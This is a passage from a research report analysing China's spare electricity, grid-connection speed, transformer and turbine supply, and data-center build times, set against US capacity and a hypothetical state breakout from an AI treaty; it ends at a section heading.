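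Firm capacity is then about 1,890 GW. The government forecasts a winter peak of about 1,520 GW, according to *今冬供暖季能源供应总体能够满足需求* (2026), a report by the state news agency 新华社. That leaves a margin of 370 GW, or 24 percent of the peak. Keeping 15 percent in reserve would leave about 140 GW for new users. This calculation leaves out batteries, which can carry midday solar power into the evening, and it undercounts nuclear plants. But it also assumes that every coal and gas plant is working and can deliver power to every customer.

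State Grid, which runs most of China's network, is less optimistic. For this winter it expects peak demand of 1,240 GW in its area and about 1,300 GW of reliable supply (杜 2026, *“火力全开”保供应 “电”亮万家灯火*). That leaves 60 GW, a margin of 5 percent. The supply figure probably excludes plants that are under repair or have to limit their electricity output to supply heat. It may also exclude a reserve for failures, in which case new users could have all 60 GW. Scaled up to the whole country, the 60 GW would be about 75 GW, roughly half of the 140 GW above.

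| Basis of the estimate | Spare capacity, GW | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nameplate, against the August 2026 peak | 2,600 | 167% |
| Fishman's claim, applied to the 2025 peak | 1,200 to 1,500 | 80 to 100% |
| Goldman Sachs, forecast for 2030 | About 400 | – |
| Lin and colleagues' method, winter evening in 2026–27 | 370 | 24% |
| The same, after keeping a 15 percent reserve | 140 | – |
| State Grid's area only, winter 2026–27 | 60 | 5% |

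The lower figures are the better guide to what a new cluster could draw at any hour of the year.

China is adding generating capacity very fast, but most of it does little to meet peak demand. It added 543 GW in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*. In 2026 it added 160 GW in the first half and expected to add another 240 GW in the second, according to Yicai Global's *China to Quicken Power Buildout in Second Half* (2026). The China Electricity Council counts only about 100 GW of the 2026 additions as effective capacity, which roughly matches the growth it expected in peak demand. The summer peak actually rose by only 50 GW, so the summer margin may have widened. But typhoons and heavy rain reduced air-conditioning use that August, and a hotter summer could reverse the gain.

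Chinese plants' running hours also fell, to an average of 2,406 in the first ten months of 2026, 214 fewer than a year earlier. The plants therefore ran at about a third of their rated output. New solar farms would lower that average even if the country had no spare capacity.

Data on coal plants are better evidence of a surplus. In the first half of 2026, coal plants generated 3.4 percent more electricity than a year earlier, but the average plant ran less because companies had opened so many new ones. Global Energy Monitor (2026), a research group that tracks power plants, counts 30 GW of new coal plants in those six months and only 2.7 GW of closures, and concludes that the oversupply is getting worse.

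The United States has less spare capacity. Goldman's analysts found that eight of its 13 regional grids are already at or below critical levels. Fishman compares a typical American margin of 15 percent with 80 to 100 percent for China. This exaggerates the difference, because the American figure measures firm capacity and his Chinese one apparently does not. The winter-evening estimate puts China's margin at 24 percent. China's larger advantage is the size of its power system, where each percentage point of peak demand is about 15 GW.

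### What clusters of 1, 5 and 20 GW would take

The table treats each figure as the power for a whole site, including cooling, and assumes the cluster runs at full load all year.

| | 1 GW | 5 GW | 20 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used in a year | 9 TWh | 44 TWh | 175 TWh |
| Share of China's 2025 generation | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Share of Goldman's 400 GW | 0.3% | 1.3% | 5% |
| Share of State Grid's 60 GW | 2% | 8% | 33% |

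*China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10,600 TWh in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. China's demand grows by about 500 TWh a year, so even 20 GW of clusters would add only about as much demand as four months of that growth. Peak demand is a tighter limit. By State Grid's figures, it could connect 5 GW fairly comfortably this winter, but 20 GW would take a third of its margin.

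New clusters adding 5 GW of demand a year during a six-and-a-half-year wait for turbines would need 32 GW in total, about half of State Grid's margin.

Other users are competing for the same surplus. The Daily Star's *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* argues that China is building plants largely to keep up with ordinary demand growth. The government plans to add 1,500 GW between 2026 and 2030, but two thirds of it would be renewable. The official forecast for 2026 was that peak demand would grow by 70 to 90 GW, according to 康 (2026), in *高温大考下的城市“隐形电厂”*. At that rate, the peak would grow by 350 to 450 GW over five years, and the 500 GW of planned non-renewable capacity is only a little more than that.

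Existing data centers are growing too. *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* (Zhao, Fan and Han, 2026) reports that computing used 196 TWh in 2025, an average of 22 GW. It cites a government research institute that expects 500 TWh by 2030, or 700 TWh if AI grows explosively. Wood Mackenzie's *Powering China's data centres* forecasts 479 TWh. The institute's range averages 57 to 80 GW, so ordinary growth could take another 35 to 58 GW before any breakout. A treaty that capped AI would presumably slow that growth and leave more spare capacity for a state that later withdrew.

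Fishman answers such doubts by saying that if renewable projects can't keep pace with AI, China can run its idle coal plants until renewables catch up. China has about 1,330 GW of coal plants, so to supply 20 GW of clusters, each plant would have to run only about 130 more hours a year, or five and a half days.

Coal plants can add those hours only when they are not already running at full power, and they may be when demand peaks. But supply is that tight for only a few hours a year. In August 2026, demand exceeded the previous year's record on only seven days. A cluster that shut down for four hours on each of those days would have lost 0.3 percent of a year's computing. The government could instead keep the cluster running and cut the power supply to factories.

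Grid operators already use milder versions of both. On July 14, 2026, when demand reached 1,551 GW, data centers moved non-urgent computing away from the peak and office buildings raised their air-conditioning settings by one degree, according to 康. A state that accepted such measures could connect more clusters than its firm margin alone would support.

### The shortages of 2021 and 2022

China rationed electricity in 2021 and 2022 even though its power plants had more than enough rated capacity to meet demand. In 2021 coal was scarce and expensive, but the government limited what power companies could charge for electricity, so many coal plants lost money on every unit they sold and cut their output. Some provinces also restricted factories to meet targets for energy use. In August 2022 a drought shrank the rivers of Sichuan, which depends heavily on hydropower, just as a heatwave raised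 demand for air conditioning. Officials closed factories there to save electricity for homes.

The plants existed in both years, but they lacked affordable coal or enough water. A large reserve margin gives little protection against such shortages, because the formula counts a coal plant's full capacity whether or not it has coal. In 2018, Lin and colleagues projected a national margin of 30 to 53 percent for 2020, the year before the first of these shortages.

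China has since built many more plants and changed how it secures fuel. At the end of October 2026, power stations held more than 210 million tonnes of coal, enough for 36 days. The government loosened its limits on coal-power prices in late 2021, so plants can pass on more of their fuel costs. It also pays coal plants for being available. 王 and 黄 find that these payments now roughly cover the plants' fixed costs. A plant can therefore stay open as a reserve without selling much electricity.

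Stronger links between regions also help. State Grid expects to be able to move more than 200 GW between regions this winter, according to 杜.

Extreme cold or a fuel shortage could still leave some areas short of power at peak hours, an official of the energy regulator said in *国家能源局：今年迎峰度冬全国电力供需总体平衡* (王, 2026), but he expected transfers from other areas to cover the gap. The regulator also warned of ice on power lines, frozen wind turbines and snow on solar panels in several southern provinces, including Guizhou, which has one of the country's largest groups of data centers.

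The southwest is still exposed to drought, and its demand is growing quickly. Electricity use in Sichuan, Chongqing and Tibet was more than 12 percent higher in July 2026 than a year earlier (林, 2026, *全国用电负荷再创新高*). A government that wanted reliable power for a cluster would do better to choose the northern coal regions.

### Moving the clusters to the power

National totals hide large differences between regions. For 2014, the last year for which Lin and colleagues had full data, they estimated these margins:

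| Regional grid | Reserve margin in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Northeastern | 64% |
| Northwestern | 49% |
| Southern | 35% |
| Northern | 24% |
| Eastern | 16% |
| Central | 15% |

The numbers are old, but power supply is still tight in the east and center. The China Electricity Council expected shortages of spare capacity in some provinces in the southwest, center and east in the summer of 2026. Shanghai's demand peaked at 42.2 GW in 2025, while plants in the city never produced more than 23.7 GW at once, according to 上海市经济信息化委's *上海电力供应环境可持续性关键绩效指标报告（2025年度）* (2026), a city government report. The rest came from elsewhere in China.

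However, Anders Hove of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies says in Al Jazeera's *China's secret weapon in AI race with US?* that most Chinese data centers are in or near the large eastern cities. He says these areas have supply difficulties of their own and have restricted new data centers.

The government's answer is its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" policy. Since 2022 it has steered new data centers toward eight national hubs, many of them in the west, and it requires the new centers to get more than 80 percent of their power from green sources. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) reports that the largest groups of data centers are now in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia. These regions are among those that waste the most wind and solar power because the grid can't absorb it. The energy plan for 2026 to 2030 also promotes direct connections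 between data centers and wind or solar farms.

Critics doubt that computing can move so easily. Zhao and colleagues quote an executive who says that sending training data from east to west over the network might take months, so companies sometimes transport hard drives instead. They also consider it nearly impossible to move services that must answer users instantly. Neither problem would do much to stop a breakout, because a state could send the drives by truck or plane, and a training cluster doesn't need to be near the model's users. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* blames the policy for competition between local governments, overbuilding and idle data centers. Idle data centers are a poor return on investment, but a state in a hurry could fill one that already has a power connection.

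Wasted wind and solar power is available only at certain hours. In Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia 300 km from Beijing, a data center project with wind, solar and batteries uses 848 million kilowatt-hours of its own green power a year, an average of 97 MW. That is about a tenth of what a gigawatt campus needs. A much larger cluster would rely on coal plants and the grid for most of its power at night and in calm weather.

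Local grids in the hubs are also small. Demand in eastern Inner Mongolia reached a record 9.36 GW on July 22, 2026, the fifth record that month, according to 人民网 (2026), the website of the *People's Daily*. The utility described growing pressure on supply and listed rationing as its last resort. A 5 GW cluster would raise that peak by more than half, and 20 GW would more than triple it.

Much smaller additions have already strained some cities. Data centers account for 26 percent of the load in Datong, a coal city in the north, and nearly 30 percent in Zhangjiakou, near Beijing. In Guizhou's Gui'an New Area, the utility had to build a 500,000-volt substation to double the capacity of the local grid.

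Some of the inland surplus already has customers. Xinjiang has coal plants built to supply long-distance lines, including a line to Zhengzhou in central China. The government could put a cluster beside such a plant and divert the plant's output to it, but the area around Zhengzhou would then lose electricity, and central China already has less spare capacity than most regions. Lines between provinces and regions can carry 278 GW in total, about 18 percent of record national demand, so other provinces could replace only part of a large loss.

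Sharing between provinces has limits too. Lin and colleagues found that operators still balanced supply and demand mainly within each province. They give the example of two areas that peak at different times, one at 10 GW and the other at 5 GW, each with no capacity beyond its own peak. Their combined demand peaks at 13 GW, so sharing their 15 GW of capacity would give them a 15 percent margin. The central government could order provinces to share wherever the lines between them can carry more power.

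## What a government can speed up by command

A government order can move a cluster to the front of a queue, settle a dispute over costs or take equipment from another customer. It does much less to speed up physical work. China's government also has jurisdiction over the factories that make most of the world's transformers. But queues seem to be shorter in China than in the United States, so an order could save less time there.

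### Transformers

China makes about 60 percent of the world's transformers, according to a China Electricity Council official quoted in *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom* (Pan, 2026). Transformer Technology (2026) puts the industry's 2025 output at more than 300 billion yuan ($43.5 billion). Exports rose 36 percent that year to 64.6 billion yuan. That is about a fifth of output by value, and the government could keep those transformers for domestic use.

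Most of these exports would be useless at a substation. The average unit cost $28,200, while a large power transformer costs millions, so nearly all must have been small. A better guide is the transformer capacity China adds to its own high-voltage grid. In 2025 it added 320 gigavolt-amperes (GVA) at 220,000 volts and above, according to a June 2026 stock-exchange filing by Wangbian Electric, a Chongqing maker of transformers and electrical steel. A one-gigawatt campus needs 1.5 to 4.6 GVA, so twenty campuses would need the equivalent of 9 to 29 percent of that year's additions.

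Evidence on how long Chinese buyers wait is poor. The Henan government's *Why Chinese transformers are in high demand globally* (2026) claims that Chinese manufacturers often deliver far faster than the 18 months to two years typical of Western ones, but gives no Chinese figure. In Huanqiu's *订单已排到2027年底!“电力心脏”,全球爆单!*, a manager in Foshan says her company delivers in less than a fifth of the Western time. That would be about 25 weeks, but her factory mainly makes dry-type transformers, which have no oil tank and are usually much smaller. A UBS analyst quoted in SunSirs' *Global Transformer Shortage Widens as China Firms Ramp Up Production* says delivery from China to foreign customers takes 18 months to two years, the same range that the Henan government gives for Western manufacturers.

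Many Chinese transformer factories were also running at full capacity in April 2026, and some had production schedules extending into 2027, according to SMM's *Transformer Makers in China See Booming Exports, Production Backlogs till 2027* (2026). Huanqiu reported that one factory in Jiangsu had orders until the end of 2027. A customer who ordered from it in April would have waited about 20 months, compared with an average of about 12 months for large units across Asia-Pacific.

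If the work itself takes 6 to 14 months, moving to the front of the queue saves 6 to 14 months of a 20-month wait, but at most 6 months of a 12-month wait. In the United States, the same move saves about 15 months on the cautious estimate.

Some Chinese manufacturers probably have room for more orders. Wangbian's average price per unit of transformer capacity fell by 6.5 percent in 2025, which the company blames partly on competition and on customers who choose the lowest bid. American transformer prices have risen 77 percent since 2019, according to Power Magazine. But Wangbian began selling transformers of 220,000 volts and above only in 2024, so its prices are weak evidence about the largest transformers. The credit-rating company Dagong finds that high-end grid equipment is in short supply, while simpler equipment is plentiful. A government in a hurry would therefore do well to design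 its campuses around common equipment sizes.

Steel is unlikely to hold China back. Its mills made 3.37 million tonnes of grain-oriented steel in 2025 and had capacity for 4.02 million. Wangbian reports that the price fell from about 19,400 yuan a tonne at its 2023 peak to 11,100 at its lowest in 2024. SMM's *High-end High-Induction Grain-Oriented Steel Expected to Maintain Stable and Improving Trend* reports that the surplus is in ordinary grades and that the best grades are persistently scarce. But the five 300 MVA transformers for a campus weigh at most 925 tons in total, so even if they were solid steel, twenty campuses would use only about half a percent of a year's output. SMM's *Demand Surge! Boosting China's 2025 Annual Export Volume of Electrical Steel* (2025) also forecast that China would export more than 700,000 tonnes of this steel in 2025.

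### Who loses the transformers

Foreign customers would be the easiest to disappoint. Pan lists Southeast Asia, Europe, the Middle East and Africa as the main buyers. In *Why China Delivers Large Transformers for AIDC Faster Than the U.S.?*, Liao found from 2024 trade data that the United States buys few of its largest transformers from China. The country imported nearly $3 billion of oil-filled transformers above 10 MVA that year, mostly from Mexico, South Korea, Brazil and Europe.

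A Chinese export ban would still affect American buyers indirectly. A Saudi or German utility that lost its Chinese order would turn to South Korean or European factories, where American utilities are already waiting for their own orders. The effect would be more direct for transformers between 0.65 and 10 MVA, because China is among America's top five suppliers of these. Data centers use many transformers of this size on site.

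China would gain more from the factories' production slots than from the finished exports, because a transformer built for North America's 60 hertz could overheat on China's 50 hertz grid. The magnetic flux in a transformer's core is proportional to voltage divided by frequency, so at the same voltage the core would carry a fifth more flux in China, which could saturate it.

The government could also postpone domestic projects and redirect their equipment. State Grid plans to invest 4 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030, 40 percent more than in the previous five years, so it has many orders that could be redirected. Taking the two large transformers from its new 500,000-volt substation in southern Beijing, for example, would delay additional supply to that part of the city. Taking transformers from a project that links coal or wind regions to the rest of the grid could be self-defeating,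 because the clusters may need that power.

Part of China's speed comes from planning that no emergency order can reproduce. Liao argues that manufacturers expand early because state companies plan grid projects years ahead and repeatedly build similar ones. This is plausible, but Liao gives no Chinese delivery times to support it. The explanation also implies that a sudden, unplanned jump in demand would strain Chinese factories too.

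### Turbines

China has less control over large gas turbines. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi hold about 80 percent of the world market, according to Caixin's *China’s Power-Equipment Makers Ride AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), and Chinese factories have long relied on foreign designs for the biggest models. Dongfang Electric shipped the first Chinese-designed heavy-duty turbines for export, three units for Kazakhstan, only in November 2025. An analyst cited by Caixin thinks Chinese companies still lag in the hottest-running, most efficient machines. If foreign suppliers cut China off after it left a treaty, the government could not quickly replace their parts by ordering Chinese factories to make them.

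But China can get firm power without gas. Coal plants use steam turbines, which Chinese companies design and build themselves. China opened 30 GW of coal plants in the first half of 2026, as much capacity as GE Vernova hopes to produce in gas turbines in all of 2030. Those plants resulted from decisions made years earlier, and a new one would take two years or more to build. A government order for more coal plants would therefore not help the first clusters, which would have to run on existing plants, but it could help restore the reserve margin later.

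Beijing would directly hurt American developers by blocking exports of smaller gas units. In the months up to April 2026, Yantai Jereh, a company in Shandong, signed four contracts with American customers for gas turbine generators, one of them worth $182 million. Beijing could stop such deliveries just as American companies were trying to respond to its withdrawal from the treaty.

### Is connecting a "non-issue"?

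The energy consultant David Fishman calls grid connection "a non-issue in China" for new data centers, according to Energy Connects. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes energy and transmission as the main limits on data-center growth outside China. Lin Boqiang of Xiamen University claims that China can build substations faster and more cheaply than Western countries and so avoid their delays, according to *Role as transformer producer enhanced* (Zheng, 2026), an article in the state-owned *China Daily*. None of these sources gives a waiting time in months.

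The steps in China's connection procedure resemble the American ones. Under State Grid's connection rules, the utility takes the application, surveys the site and decides how to supply it. It then builds whatever the grid needs, reviews the customer's designs, inspects the work during and after construction, signs a supply contract and installs the meter.

The paperwork is faster in China, though. State Grid plans, owns and operates most of the network, so a developer there deals with one company. Its branch in Jiyuan, a city in Henan, attached a list of time limits to its 2020 plan for simplifying applications. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) gives three to six months as the typical time for a Chinese construction permit, and longer for complex projects in major cities. Anthropic, an AI company that wants faster approvals in the United States, attributes the speed to looser standards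 and to central directives that cap how many days a city may take.

Construction is also fast. In April 2019, workers began a 1,000,000-volt line, about 320 km long, from Zhangbei, northwest of Beijing, to Xiong'an. The line and its new substation entered service 16 months later, in August 2020. The line from Hami in Xinjiang to Chongqing, which is about 2,260 km long and can carry 8 GW, took 22 months, from August 2023 to June 2025.

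These times leave out planning. The government had included the Hami line in its plan for 2021 to 2025, so the full wait was considerably longer than 22 months. Even so, China builds far more lines than the United States. It completed 47,529 km of lines at 220,000 volts and above in 2025. Anthropic cites a count of 55 miles (89 km) of new high-voltage lines in the United States in 2023, although that count starts at a higher voltage.

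Fishman's description probably fits a data center of ordinary size in a region where lines have spare capacity, but it fits a gigawatt cluster less well. Where local lines are full, even a Chinese utility may need more than a year to build new ones, and an order from Beijing can't remove most of that time. The cluster's best chance of a fast connection is to take over another user's.

### Taking over a smelter's connection

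Aluminum smelters are good candidates because, like training clusters, they use a lot of electricity around the clock. A smelter passes current through molten salt to separate aluminum from oxygen, which takes about 13.5 megawatt-hours per tonne. A plant that makes 500,000 tonnes a year therefore uses 6.75 million megawatt-hours, a steady load of about 770 MW.

If China closed the smelter, the grid could supply a 770 MW cluster on the same site without new power plants or long lines. At a little over two kilowatts per chip, as at Abilene, the cluster could run more than 350,000 chips. China would lose about 1 percent of its aluminum output, which is roughly 44 million tonnes a year. At that output, its smelters together draw about 68 GW, more than the 60 GW that State Grid expects to have spare this winter. Some smelters have their own coal plants next door, which a cluster could also take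 over.

The site would still need about four new 300 MVA transformers, including a spare. The existing ones feed equipment that produces direct current at one or two thousand volts for smelting, and chips need a different supply. The cluster could keep the incoming lines and much of the switchgear. Even with priority, the new transformers would take 6 to 14 months, unless the government diverted suitable ones from another project. Builders could put up the data halls in the meantime.

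Closing a smelter is also hard to undo, because restarting its cells takes months. The metal and salt in the cells freeze within hours if the power fails, so operators would have to shut the cells down in stages. The smelter's workers would lose their jobs, and manufacturers would have to import aluminum or pay more for it.

Companies have made similar conversions without a government order. Coinmint has run a bitcoin mine at a former Alcoa smelter in Massena, New York, since 2018. The Institute for Progress (IFP) suggests building AI clusters at coal plants that are retiring, because much of the electrical infrastructure is already there.

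### What an order cannot shorten

Manufacturers have to dry a transformer's insulation before putting it in the tank. More heat speeds up the drying, but too much damages the paper around the windings. After crews fill a large unit with oil on site, it has to stand for several days to let trapped gas escape before they switch it on. A manufacturer could skip some of the factory tests, but any defect would then show up at the campus. Replacing a failed transformer could take another 6 to 14 months, many times longer than the tests.

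Concrete also takes time to harden, and engineers usually specify its strength at 28 days. Additives and heating can speed up hardening, but loading concrete too early is dangerous. In November 2016, a cooling tower under construction at the Fengcheng power station in Jiangxi collapsed and killed more than 70 workers. Investigators found that crews working to a shortened schedule had removed the supports before the concrete was strong enough.

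Commissioning, the checks before normal operation, comes last because it needs the finished equipment. Engineers have to confirm that protective relays disconnect the right circuit during a fault. A new coal unit in China normally has to run at full load for 168 hours before its builders hand it over.

Most of these steps take days or weeks, so together they add perhaps a month or two to a well-run project. A government could skip some of them at a few sites and keep spare transformers in case of failure. If it used the same shortcut at twenty campuses, one mistake could stop all twenty.

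### The power plant at Oak Ridge

The United States showed in the Second World War how fast a government could build a power plant with almost unlimited priority. The Manhattan Project, which developed the atomic bomb, enriched uranium at K-25, a factory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Even a short power cut could have set enrichment back by weeks, so the project gave K-25 its own coal-fired plant.

Surveyors started on the site on May 31, 1943, and builders the next day. Workers began installing the first boiler in October and fired it up on April 7, 1944, ten months after construction began. The third and last boiler followed on November 2, 17 months after the start of construction. The plant's 14 turbine generators had a combined output of 238 MW, more than enough for the first 100,000 chips at Colossus.

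Priority mattered most for the generators. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had to overrule the head of the wartime utilities office to get them, so other users went without. Priority spared Groves the wait in the queue, but the boilers and foundations still took most of a year.

Building quickly also led to waste. Engineers designed the power plant before they had settled the design of the K-25 factory, so they made the plant able to supply several frequencies. Nearly all of K-25 ended up running on the ordinary 60 hertz.

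K-25's power was ready before the factory could use it. The factory didn't begin to process uranium until January 1945, largely because its builders had struggled to make the porous barriers that separate uranium isotopes. A state that gave the same priority to powering its AI clusters might have to wait for chips instead.

With its rented turbines, xAI powered its first cluster sooner than this and without any government order.

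### Rivalry and half-empty data centers

China's record with data centers is a reason to doubt that its government would use such powers well. Under the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" policy, local governments rushed to build, often assuming that state companies and public agencies would provide demand, much of which never came. Balavadze (2026), in *China's AI Strategy*, reports typical utilization of only 20 to 30 percent and a growing number of cancelled projects.

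Provincial officials have reasons to compete for clusters even when another province has a better site, because a cluster brings investment and prestige, while giving up electricity for a neighboring province's cluster brings neither. If Beijing announced a national emergency program, each province could present its own project as the most urgent, and priority status would mean little if every project had it. American war agencies ran into this problem in 1942, when they issued more top-priority orders than factories could fill. The government then switched to allotting fixed amounts of steel, copper and aluminum.

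Beijing has since tightened its control. Balavadze describes a national review that sets minimum utilization levels, requires developers to sign up customers in advance and bars local governments from smaller projects. The review adds an approval step, but the government could waive it for a cluster it wanted.

The failed projects could help in a breakout. The eight hubs hold close to two million racks, which would draw about 5 GW at China's standard measure of 2.5 kilowatts each. If 70 to 80 percent of that were really idle, the hubs would have 3.5 to 4 GW of connected capacity to spare. This estimate is optimistic because low utilization can also mean that machines are switched on but doing little work. The space is also scattered over many sites, and halls built for 2.5-kilowatt racks would need new cooling and wiring for modern AI racks.

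The mix of chips would be a further problem. Balavadze notes that the hubs use both Nvidia chips and Chinese ones such as Huawei's Ascend, which makes it hard to run them as one system. The government hopes to link computing centers across the country by 2028, but getting their machines to work together takes engineers much longer than it takes the government to order a province to hand over a building.

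### What the United States could order

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president require American companies to fill government-designated orders before others. It also lets the government offer loans and purchase commitments to expand production. IFP proposes using the act to speed up permits and relieve the shortage of gas turbines. The act's authority over factory orders is well established, but its use for permits is less tested.

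Priority orders would cover GE Vernova's main turbine factory, but only the fifth or so of its large transformers that the country makes itself.

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary, in an emergency, order power plants to run and utilities to make temporary connections. The Energy Department has used this power since May 2025 to keep coal plants open past their planned closing dates, starting with the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan. IFP counts 74 coal plants, totaling 35 GW, due to retire by the end of 2029. Keeping them open would preserve that capacity, but a cluster would still need lines and a substation to use it.

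Building on federal land could avoid many local obstacles. Anthropic proposes leasing military and Energy Department sites to developers, who would then need no state or local zoning permits. Power lines that cross only federal land also avoid state and local approval. In the West, large areas of federal land lie within 15 miles of existing or planned transmission lines. For other routes, Anthropic points to laws that let the Energy Department approve certain lines itself in partnership with private developers. As a last resort, it suggests requiring utilities to connect projects that are critical to national security.

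Federal projects need environmental review, which can take years. Anthropic recommends reviewing the general effects of AI data centers before anyone chooses a site, and exempting some national-security projects from the usual procedure. IFP goes further and proposes "Special Compute Zones" where the government would coordinate permits and finance for clusters of at least 5 GW.

Opponents could challenge many of these orders in court, and judges could suspend some of them. Even without lawsuits, the utility would have to wait for transformers and build the line. Anthropic also recommends a strategic reserve of grid equipment and turbines. Finished units in a warehouse would avoid both the queue and the manufacturing time, but the government would have to choose common sizes and buy them years before it needed them.

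## What China's AI data centers show about build times

As far as outside researchers can tell, China has none of the world's largest AI clusters, despite having spare power and a helpful government. This suggests that those two advantages aren't enough to build clusters fast. The best-documented Chinese site, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, belongs to Huawei, the country's biggest developer of AI chips. It reached 170 MW of IT power in August 2026, 34 months after workers began clearing the land. Three American sites took between 13 and 29 months to reach a gigawatt of total power.

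### How cooling equipment reveals power use

Nearly all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used high-resolution images of Horinger to record the type, size and number of cooling units on each building. From these they estimated how much heat the units could remove, and so how much power the computers inside could draw. For example, if a roof holds 20 units that can each remove 3 MW of heat, and four of them are spares, the computers below can draw up to 48 MW.

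Cooling units also show which buildings are meant for AI. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the North zone have few cooling towers. Modern AI servers tend to have more than ten times the industry's average power density, so Cottier and Bye left the North zone out. The four complete buildings in the other two zones have enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

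A building with enough cooling may still be empty, so the researchers also looked for signs of operation. One image shows what appears to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, the fans have colored "ghosts", which turning blades can leave because satellite cameras can record each color at a slightly different moment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of the site, also allows for empty racks in its estimates, because only about 76 percent of the racks in the surrounding development zone are reportedly occupied. Seventy-six percent of 286 MW is 217 MW, almost exactly what Epoch AI expects the four buildings to draw once all are running.

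### Horinger, building by building

Land clearing began in all three zones on October 8, 2023, after an official ceremony. The table shows what has happened to the buildings with dense cooling since then.

| Building | Earlier progress | Running | IT power added, MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Structure complete in February 2025 | June 2025 | 42 |
| 4 | Structure complete in February 2025, except for several cooling towers | May 2026 | 45 |
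| 5 | Shell under construction in February 2025 | August 2026 | 83 |
| 2 | Shell under construction in February 2025 | December 2026 (estimate) | 46 |
| 6 | Under construction in August 2026 | February 2028 (estimate) | 135 |

Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years on average from the start of the shell to nearly full operation. That average includes a long pause at building 4. Its structure was almost as far along as building 1's in February 2025, but it started running 11 months after building 1. Workers had mostly finished the paving and landscaping around it by June 2025. In March 2026 the cooling towers were in place, but a crane still stood over the building and no vapor was visible. Cooling towers are fairly ordinary equipment, so Huawei could probably have installed them sooner if it had needed the building.

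Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales, assuming chips go into service four months after Huawei sells them. They estimate that the three running buildings hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these provide about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. They calculated that this was 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which lowers the figure for Horinger to about 5.5 percent.

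### Faster building at Ulanqab and Wuhu

VNET, a company that rents out data centers, built faster at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, where it got more power into use in 20 months than Huawei did in 34. According to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, land clearing began in March 2024, the first building was running by July 2025 and four were running by December. The four buildings have 221 MW of IT power and chips equivalent to about 123,000 H100s, possibly owned by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

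Epoch AI says the eastern buildings each took roughly a year from clearing to operation, but by its own dates the first took 15 months and the second 19. VNET cleared the land for the western buildings in late 2024, and they were still incomplete in mid-2026, so they are on track to take about two years. Because VNET has built faster on the same site, something other than how fast Chinese builders can work must explain at least part of the delay.

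The starting dates at Ulanqab are less certain than those at Horinger because Epoch AI assumed that fitting out the first four buildings took three months after the structure was complete. Images from March 2026 confirm that four buildings were running by then, but the assumed dates would not show whether any of them had waited a month or two for chips.

Huawei's other large AI campus is at Wuhu in eastern China. Huawei shares the site with three state telecom companies, according to TechRadar's *China's Project Stargate rival is pushing new data centers across the country*. Epoch AI estimates that a building there, similar to those at Horinger, took 550 days to become fully operational, about six months less than the Horinger average, even though eastern China has less spare power than the north. This is only one building, but its build time doesn't support the idea that the region with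 the most spare power builds fastest.

Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs for other large AI sites and examined several closely. Of those, they think only Ulanqab and Wuhu are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

### A survey of 1,000 sites and a reported gigawatt

Chinese construction looks better in a much wider survey. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes a database of more than 1,000 Chinese data centers that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in September. These have over 24 GW of capacity, compared with 56 GW in the United States at the end of 2026. About 20 GW more has a planned completion date, and companies have announced about another 30 GW. The totals include all kinds of data centers, and many were built for ordinary business customers and are unsuited to AI.

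Everlyn and colleagues say that China "routinely delivers" 100 MW sites in under 12 months, largely free of power constraints, labor shortages and protests. Builders save time by assembling the sites from standard modules. Tencent was already using its third modular design in 2014.

Twelve months is half the time Huawei's buildings took at Horinger, but the two figures probably have different end points. Most large Chinese data-center users rent their buildings, and a landlord can deliver a finished building before the tenant has installed any servers. Epoch AI's two years for Huawei run until the building is almost fully in use. Some or all of the one-year difference could therefore be time spent installing equipment or waiting for it.

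The largest Chinese AI site in the news would be several times the size of Horinger. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), the Beijing company that makes the GLM models, had finished a 1 GW data center using only Chinese chips. *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (Chang, 2026) attributes the same claim to people familiar with the matter and says Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Only part of the site was running, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026).

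The part of Z.ai's site that is already running is probably small. Horinger's 170 MW serves about 113,000 chips, or 1.5 kW per chip. If Z.ai's gigawatt includes cooling and other overhead, a full site would hold roughly 450,000 to 550,000 such chips, about a third of what Huawei is likely to make this year. 凤凰网科技's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026), a Chinese news site's detailed retelling of the Bloomberg report, mentions several Z.ai clusters of more than 10,000 chips each, and a cluster of 10,000 needs about 15 MW.

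Z.ai may also lack the money to fill its site. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Horinger's first 170 MW at $6.4 billion, so filling Z.ai's site at the same cost per megawatt would take $25 billion or more. Z.ai has raised only billions of dollars from share sales and was expecting annual recurring revenue of about $1 billion. It could rent the chips or add them over several years. But Cottier and Bye, writing four months after the report, did not name the site among those likely to match Horinger.

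凤凰网科技 gives no location or starting date for the site, so even if Z.ai has finished a gigawatt of data halls, the report can't show how long they took to build or whether the grid can supply them at full load.

### Why Huawei's chips need more power

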